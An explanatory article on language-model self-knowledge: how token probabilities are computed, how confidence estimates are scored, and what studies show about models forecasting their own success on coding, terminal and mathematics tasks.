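# Can a language model predict its own success and report its own token probabilities?

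## What the questions ask and how the answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, so people can ask a model in ordinary language how likely it is to finish a programming task, how sure it is of an answer it just gave, or what probability it assigns to a particular word. The model usually replies with a number.

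Any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, probabilities or internal states is a self-report, and most self-reports are hard to check. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The description included the claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which the model could not have done. A reported probability is easier to check, because an experimenter can give the model the programming task and test its code, read the computed probability of a word out of the model, or ask the same question several hundred times and count the answers.

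A success estimate is a model's stated probability that it will complete, or has completed, a given task. Researchers have collected these estimates since 2022. A stated confidence is a model's written probability that a particular answer of its own is correct.

### How a model picks the next token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the procedure with a toy example, a customer-support program that must do something about a refund request. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network converts the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) at the last position, and this vector carries information from the earlier positions too. Comparing it with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary gives every token a raw score, or logit. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so the softmax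 function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the vocabulary size, and $T$ is the temperature, which is set outside the network. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

The toy vocabulary has four tokens, with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to about 19.125, so the first token gets a probability of 12.182/19.125, or 0.637. A smaller $T$ stretches the differences between the logits, which concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a larger $T$ makes the probabilities more equal.

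| Next token | Logit | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | At $T = 1$ | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then chooses a token. A greedy decoder always takes the most likely one. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range and takes the token whose segment contains it. At $T = 1$, a draw of 0.5 selects the token for looking up the order, and a draw of 0.7 selects the token for escalating the case. Some decoders first keep only the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p), and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. The decoder appends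 the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new set of probabilities from the longer text.

The loop feeds only the token back into the model, without its probability of 0.637. So when a user asks a model for one of its own probabilities and it outputs "about 60%", it generates those tokens like any others, drawing each from a new distribution. No step in the loop copies the earlier probability into the reply. The network can still use its internal vectors from earlier positions, so the answer could still be accurate.

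A model has even less access to its temperature setting, because temperature is applied after the logits are computed and affects the network only through the tokens the decoder picks. Some current models also don't let users change it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, users of this Anthropic model must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset.

### Three numbers for one question

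Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and samples its reply at temperature 1. In this invented example, the reply opens with "Sydney" with probability 0.45, "Canberra" with 0.25, "The" with 0.20 and "It" with 0.10. Half of the replies that open with "The" or "It" ("The capital is…", "It's…") go on to name Sydney, and the other half name Canberra.

The token probability of "Sydney" at the start of the reply is 0.45. The share of samples that give Sydney as their answer is 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.60. The chance that Sydney is correct is 0, since the capital is Canberra.

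The difference between 0.45 and 0.60 comes from wording. To remove its effect, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample a model repeatedly and have a second model reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The resulting counts give the answer distribution, which is how often the model gives each possible final answer to the same prompt. Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible for all but very short replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

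The difference between 0.60 and 0 has to do with what training rewards. A token probability of 0.7 estimates how often a token follows a text, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading it as a degree of belief in a proposition. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) make a related point with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained on faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model rewarded for each correct guess should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right more often than any mixture. Both models do what they were trained to do, but only the first one's token probability is the chance of heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model write it out. How well that works depends on how accurate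 the written numbers are, which has to be tested by experiment.

Over many questions, an answer's share can still match how often such answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by taking the most common answer to each question and checking whether, for example, answers with a 70% share were right 70% of the time. Models that had only been through pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, came close when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions did not reliably come close, and neither did pre-trained models that reasoned step by step before answering. A well-calibrated model can give 60% to Sydney, the wrong capital, as long as the most common answer is right on about 60% of the questions where it has that share.

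"The chance of being correct" also means different things before and after the model answers. Before the model replies, its chance of getting the Australian question right is 0.40, the share of samples that say Canberra. Once it has given a particular reply, that reply is either right or wrong, and a good estimate should move towards 1 or 0 as far as the evidence allows. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this difference. Its models state one probability before reasoning and another after answering. The method compares the first with the success rate over many attempts at the same prompt, and the second with the correctness of the single answer.

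The probability a model gives an answer depends on the text before it, so it has no definite value until that text is specified. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling would turn one set of scores into the other.

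### Scoring the estimates

Researchers can compare a model's reported token probability directly with the computed value. If the model reports 0.60 and the computed value is 0.45, the error is 0.15. Success estimates are harder to score because each task ends in either success or failure. A single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 0.7 was right, so the estimates have to be scored over many tasks.

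Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events assigned a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of four tasks. Four tasks are far too few for a real test but enough to show the arithmetic. The model's estimates are 0.9 and 0.7 for the two tasks it then solves, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the two it fails.

Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses this measure for coding tasks. Here the average estimate is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.5, so the overconfidence is 0.25. The measure is easy to read but coarse, because a model that greatly overestimates its success on hard tasks and underestimates it equally on easy ones could score zero.

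Discrimination is how well the estimates separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the four-task example, the successes received estimates of 0.9 and 0.7, and the failures received 0.8 and 0.6. That makes four pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher estimate in every pair except 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

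The Brier score takes level and order together. It is the average squared distance between the estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the four tasks, the score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.36)/4, or 0.275. Squaring the errors means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true chance of success. If that chance is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

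Expected calibration error, or ECE, gets at calibration alone. It sorts the estimates into $M$ bins by size and compares the average estimate in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the success rate there, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many of the $N$ estimates it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

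The table compares the model with a baseline that always estimates 0.5 and with a corrected version of the model that subtracts 0.25 from each estimate. The ECE column uses two bins, one for estimates below 0.5 and one for estimates of 0.5 or higher.

| | On successes | On failures | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
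| Constant | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Corrected | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2125 | 0.10 |

The constant estimate does not show which tasks will fail, yet it has a better Brier score than the original estimates and a perfect ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model can push its ECE towards zero by repeating its overall accuracy for every item. ECE also depends on the bins. Ten equal bins would put each of the original estimates in a separate bin and raise the ECE from 0.25 to 0.45 without any change in the model. The choice of bins matters less with more data. Kim and Kang had at least 734 answers for each model and question set, and when they compared stated confidence with token scores, replacing the ten-bin ECE with other estimators changed the difference between the two by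 at most 0.027.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful guide for deployment because it ignores whether the stated probabilities match the actual success rates. A user who acts on a stated 90% needs the model to be right about 90% of the time. But the last row of the table gives a reason to care about ranking first. Subtracting a constant corrected the original model's overconfidence and brought its Brier score below the rival's, whereas no adjustment can produce a ranking when every stated probability is 0.5. The correction does require a record of past outcomes under the same conditions. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token scores under one prompt did not carry over to another.

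Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Reporting and inferring

A model could do well on all these measures by guessing well. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, but infers the answer from an instrument that anyone in the room could read. A report, as opposed to an inference of this kind, would draw on the state itself.

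Sampling temperature raises the same issue for models. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature was high or low. The model could not access the setting directly and could only infer it from the style of its own text. Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting influenced the answer through the text. Song and colleagues do not, because another reader of the same text could make the same judgement.

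They also ask for privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer could not get as well from the same text and behaviour. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or your words. Under their strict definition, a language model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who has only its input and output texts cannot. Song and colleagues add that the model's method must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Researchers disagree about whether models have such access.

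## Predicting success before attempting a programming task

### Estimates without words

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early test of whether a model can predict what it will get right. They worked at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), nearly all of them text predictors that had not been further trained as assistants. For their main results, they read one probability from the model's next-token prediction and trained the network to produce another, rather than asking the model to write a percentage.

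The first measure, P(True), applies to an answer the model has already given. The prompt repeats the question and the model's answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the first option. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic and HumanEval, a set of Python problems. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was badly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs than for short answers.

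The second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", comes before any answer and so is the ancestor of the success estimates in this section. To get it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training then minimised the cross-entropy loss, which for this question is

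$$L(p) = -20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, so $p = 2/3$. As with the Brier score, the loss is smallest when the estimate equals the success rate. The estimate itself came from an extra output added to the network (a "value head"). Kadavath and colleagues also considered training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and went on with the value head.

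"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports a test of its largest model on Python functions collected from GitHub. The model was trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, and a problem counted as a success if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.687 on these problems after training on trivia questions alone, and 0.881 after training on four kinds of task that included Python. Training on trivia therefore helped the model rank programming problems, but much less than training that included such problems. On tasks outside the training data, the estimates were often far from the true success rates, and mostly too low.

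A footnote in the same paper raises the possibility that the network learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. Either would produce a good AUROC, and the same doubt applies to nearly all the later work.

### Asking for a percentage

Barkan and colleagues asked ordinary chat models, with no special training, whether they would succeed at a programming task before they attempted it. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. Each problem describes a function, names the libraries to use and gives an example of how the function is used. The model has to write the function, and automatic tests check it.

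For each problem, the researchers first asked the model to predict whether it could solve the problem, without solving it, and to answer only with a percentage. The prompt warned that if the model predicted success, it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they gave the same model the problem and told it to write the function. The researchers wanted careful estimates but avoided telling the models not to be overconfident. If anything, the warning about failure should have lowered the estimates.

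All the models, from the Llama (Meta), GPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic) families, were overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates contained some information about which problems they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues then ordered the models in each family by general capability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved consistently with capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

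The fall in overconfidence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a model that states 90% for every problem becomes less overconfident by solving more of them. This explanation is more likely because BigCodeBench was one of the four benchmarks in the capability score. The AUROC trend is stronger evidence, since a constant estimate can't produce it, but the trend is based on a handful of models.

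Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. A BigCodeBench problem is small enough to solve entirely in that reasoning, so a model could report on a finished solution instead of making a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for the models that had one, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Results from mathematics suggest that this precaution was worth taking. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their chance of success on problems before and after answering them. The average AUROC was 0.61 before and 0.77 after, so a forecast made after an unnoticed attempt could look much better than one made beforehand.

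Because of this precaution, the experiment tests reasoning models with reasoning turned off, a mode few people would choose for hard work. A model might use reasoning to improve its forecast without solving the problem, for instance by listing what could go wrong, and this design can't detect that. Barkan and colleagues left reasoning on in a third experiment, which used programming tasks too long to solve in hidden text. In that experiment, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the other models did.

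### Nine contracts

Inflated estimates can do harm when they guide decisions, and in their second experiment Barkan and colleagues had the models act on their estimates. Each model played a software contractor and received nine job offers, one after another. Each job was a BigCodeBench problem that paid one dollar for a correct solution and cost one dollar for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code, and was then told whether the code had passed and what its total profit was. If it declined, it got no feedback on how it would have done. The earlier offers stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth the model had a record of its previous decisions and their results.

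If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. Someone who cares only about average profit should accept above that point and decline below it.

The researchers made half of the contracts solvable. They found 271 problems that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They then used each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts once, filling it with randomly chosen problems of the right kind. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced any problems on which either model's result differed from the original group's. At every position, 256 of the 512 contracts were solvable, and earlier results didn't help predict whether the next contract was solvable.

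Let $h$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model that accepts every contract has shares $h$ and $f$ both equal to 1 and earns nothing, as does a model that declines every contract. A model that accepts half at random also earns nothing on average. With perfect foresight, $h$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so the model earns 0.50 dollars per contract, or 4.50 dollars over all nine.

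By the fifth contract in this game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, as a model with perfect foresight would, and its profits had risen. But its AUROC had not improved, and its average estimate had fallen only somewhat and was still well above the true 50%. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its average estimate and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed around zero.

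A model can earn more without getting any better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model gives every contract one of two estimates. It gives the higher one to 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and it accepts a contract only when its estimate is above 85%. At first the two estimates are 95% and 90%, and after a few failures they drop to 90% and 80%.

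| | Average estimate | AUROC | Contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of 95% and 90% | 92.5% | 0.70 | all | 0 |
| Estimates of 90% and 80% | 85% | 0.70 | half | 20 cents |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but a 7.5-point drop in the average estimate takes the lower group below the threshold, so the model starts declining the contracts it is more likely to fail. It is still badly overconfident, since half of the contracts are unsolvable and its average estimate is 85%. Barkan and colleagues explain the real results similarly. The models were risk averse, accepting contracts only when they estimated a chance of success well above 50%, so a modest drop in their estimates produced a large drop in acceptances. This caution partly made up for their overconfidence. A model with the second row's estimates and the textbook threshold of 50% would accept every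 contract and earn nothing.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profits, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model remained overconfident. The instructions, which were the same for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.5, stated that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", so no model had to work this out by itself.

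The choice of problems limits what the game can show about self-knowledge. The game left out 676 of the 1,140 problems because some models in the original group had solved them and others had failed. Each remaining problem had been solved by all of those models or by none. A model could therefore have played perfectly by judging how hard each problem is for language models in general, without any information about itself. The 2022 footnote describes the same doubt, and the game's design makes it impossible to settle here.

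### What "rational" means here

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Their definition of rationality has two parts. First, the model should apply a consistent threshold, accepting contracts when its estimate is above the threshold and declining them when it is below. The threshold may depend on the profit so far, $w$, because someone who is three dollars down may want to choose differently from someone three dollars up. The researchers fitted a threshold to the decisions at each level of profit, and these thresholds matched almost all of the decisions.

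Second, the decisions should maximise the expected value of some utility function $u(w)$, a measure of how much a given profit is worth to the decision-maker, and utility should rise with profit. When an estimate falls exactly on the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining should be equally good:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(w)-u(w-1)}{u(w+1)-u(w)} = \frac{p_T}{1-p_T}$$

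The left side is the ratio of the utility lost by losing a dollar to the utility gained by winning one. A threshold of 0.5 makes the two equal. A threshold of 0.85 gives 0.85/0.15, so losing a dollar matters about 5.7 times as much as winning one. For all the models, losses counted more than gains.

Decisions can be rational in this sense and still lose money. A model that gives every task a 90% chance of success and accepts every contract counts as rational, even if half of its contracts fail. According to this finding, the fault lies in the models' estimates rather than in how they act on them.

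This test is less demanding than it sounds. The right side of the last equation is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so a utility function derived this way always rises with profit, and the second part of the definition is almost always met. Only the first part provides evidence. A model that accepts nearly every offer will fit almost any low threshold, so a good fit is more informative for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of its later offers.

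Barkan and colleagues also take the fit as evidence that the stated percentage reflects a confidence that guides the model's decisions. The reply format allows a simpler explanation. The model had to write its percentage and then "YES" or "NO" on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. Asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations would be a better test.

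### How people compare

None of this shows that people would do better. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, which they note would be expensive to get for long programming tasks. They instead cite *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with chatbots on several other tasks.

The closest of these to a success estimate is a drawing game in which players guess what quick sketches show, such as an owl. After five practice sketches with answers, each player predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, and afterward estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues tested 164 people and ran two chatbots 30 times each. The table gives the averages.

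| | Predicted beforehand | Actually correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

Before the task, people and ChatGPT-4 were overconfident by almost the same amount, about 0.7 of a sketch. Individual forecasts were off by an average of 2.95 sketches for people and 1.47 for ChatGPT-4, probably in part because 164 people differ more from one another than 30 runs of the same program do. Gemini predicted that it would identify ten sketches but identified fewer than one in 20. This is strange because it must have done badly in practice too, unless the practice sketches were far easier. After the task, people's estimates improved slightly, while both chatbots' estimates got worse.

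A model can forecast its total score about as well as people do, at least when it is about as good at the task. The human comparison is less useful for judging whether a model can tell in advance which items it will get wrong. Cash and colleagues report AUROCs for the drawing game of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini, and Barkan and colleagues describe the chatbots' AUROCs in that paper as comparable to their own. But the players gave their confidence ratings after each guess, whereas the BigCodeBench estimates came before any attempt. Two more of the studies, on American football results and the Oscars, asked for confidence in predictions about outside events, which is even further from forecasting one's own success at a task.

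The drawing game does offer a hint about where confidence comes from. Cash and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 20 words and compared people with ChatGPT-4. The correlation between the two was 0.88 for average confidence and 0.91 for overconfidence (1 would be a perfect match). People and the chatbot tended to be overconfident about the same sketches, as one would expect if both were responding to how easy a sketch looked. Either could also have had information about itself, since people and ChatGPT-4 found mostly the same sketches hard.

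### Models from 2026

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments date from late 2025. There seem to be no published results from the BigCodeBench or contract experiments for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the Claude trend has continued. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, were overconfident at every stage, including before they began. The closest test of models from 2026 uses command-line tasks.

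*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used two sets of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. It tested GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, and two models small enough to run on a personal computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Before starting a task, each model saw only the description and estimated its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged five such estimates per task and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. Each attempt took many steps and depended on what the computer returned, so a model could not work through the whole task before giving its estimate.

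In the table, the last column is the sum of the two before it, rounded.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 86% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 77% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 15 points | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 24 points | 56% |
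| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 41 points | 63% |

All three models were overconfident on both sets of tasks. They lowered their estimates for the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by slightly less than their success rates fell.

Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so comparing the two shows how one model's estimates change as it improves. Tmax-9B was less overconfident, mostly because it solved more tasks. On TBLite, its overconfidence was 16 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's, with about 13 of those points coming from solving more tasks and only about 3 from lower estimates. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was 17 points lower, with about 10 coming from solving more tasks. Solving more tasks may also explain most of the improvement in the Claude models' calibration on BigCodeBench.

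On TBLite, all three models would have had better Brier scores if they had given their own average success rate as the estimate for every task. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, the best of the three, but predicting its average of 72.8% every time would have scored $0.728 \times 0.272$, or 0.198. Tmax-9B scored 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.40, while predicting their own averages would have given each a score of about 0.25. The models' estimates may still have ranked the tasks usefully, but the two measures that Suvarna and colleagues used, overconfidence and the Brier score, don't measure ranking separately.

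Two of their examples show how much the estimates varied in accuracy. On a task involving the machine-learning tool MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another task, about authentication over a network connection, both models estimated 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, but Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

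The available forecasts from the leading closed models of 2026 cover questions and mathematics. Kale found that the forecasts GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 on trivia questions, the same as in mathematics, and 0.73 on logic questions.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each one a probability in August 2026 and then worked on them until the start of September. The researchers discarded 13 conjectures that were already solved or defectively stated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, equivalent to about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%), with proofs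 that a computer checked. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% each time.

The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems because its estimates for them were high, and this tends to select problems whose estimates are too high. Well-calibrated estimates would still have been accurate on average for the selected problems, so the miscalibration is real, but the gap between estimated and actual success might be smaller on problems someone else chose.

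The model's estimates were much better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714, than at giving the actual chance of success. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, or 24%, and five of the other 70, or 7%. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to try the highest-ranked conjectures first and ignore the percentages. The AUROC is uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes. These were also not independent, since one line of argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues also describe a common error in the forecasts, in which the model found a way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. For example, it gave its highest estimate, 90%, to a problem about minimal hypersurfaces (higher-dimensional relatives of soap films),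 which it reduced to a set of inequalities but could not prove them.

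## How success estimates change during and after a long coding task

Two experiments on repairs to real software found little tendency for a model's success estimates to rise during tasks it would complete and fall during the others. Forecasting should get easier as a long task goes on, because a model that has found a faulty line, changed it and rerun the program has more information than one that has only read the description.

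### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues ran their third experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. Each task gives the model a project's code and a description of a problem in it. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and tests it cannot see check the result. The model works by making tool calls, each of which runs a command or Python code and returns the output. The researchers allowed 70 calls per task, which was nearly always enough. They ran 499 of the tasks because one had a technical fault.

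After every call, the model estimated its chance of fixing the problem with its remaining calls. After submitting its changes, it gave a final estimate of the chance that they had worked. In the instructions, the researchers told the model that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its ability to do the task.

The experiment covered ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident.

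AUROC rose during the work for every OpenAI model except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. For the Sonnet models, it rose over the early calls and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues trace this to the speed at which confidence grew. The Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Their estimates on tasks they would fail rose too, but more slowly, and eventually closed the gap. Four invented tasks show the effect:

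| Point in the work | Solved tasks | Failed tasks | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 70%, 60% | 65%, 55% | 62.5% | 0.75 |
| Some calls later | 90%, 85% | 70%, 60% | 76% | 1 |
| Near the end | 95%, 90% | 95%, 85% | 91% | 0.625 |

How the researchers handled finished tasks may have strengthened this pattern. If a model submitted after, say, 25 calls, they carried its last estimate forward to all later steps. The figures for step 50 therefore combine final estimates from finished tasks with current estimates from tasks still under way. If failed attempts tended to run longer, their estimates had more time to catch up.

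Several Sonnet models' success estimates ranked their tasks significantly better when the models reviewed their submitted work. But only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better because they thought training encourages these models to notice mistakes and change course. But o1 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the other models or worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. The two Sonnet models had a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

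### A second agent as the forecaster

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run anything.

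Before the work, the second agent saw the task description and the project. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) in place. The table gives the average estimates and the AUROCs, with 95% intervals where the researchers report them.

| Model | Success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
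| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

Across all the methods tested, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. Comparing predictions from several models would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

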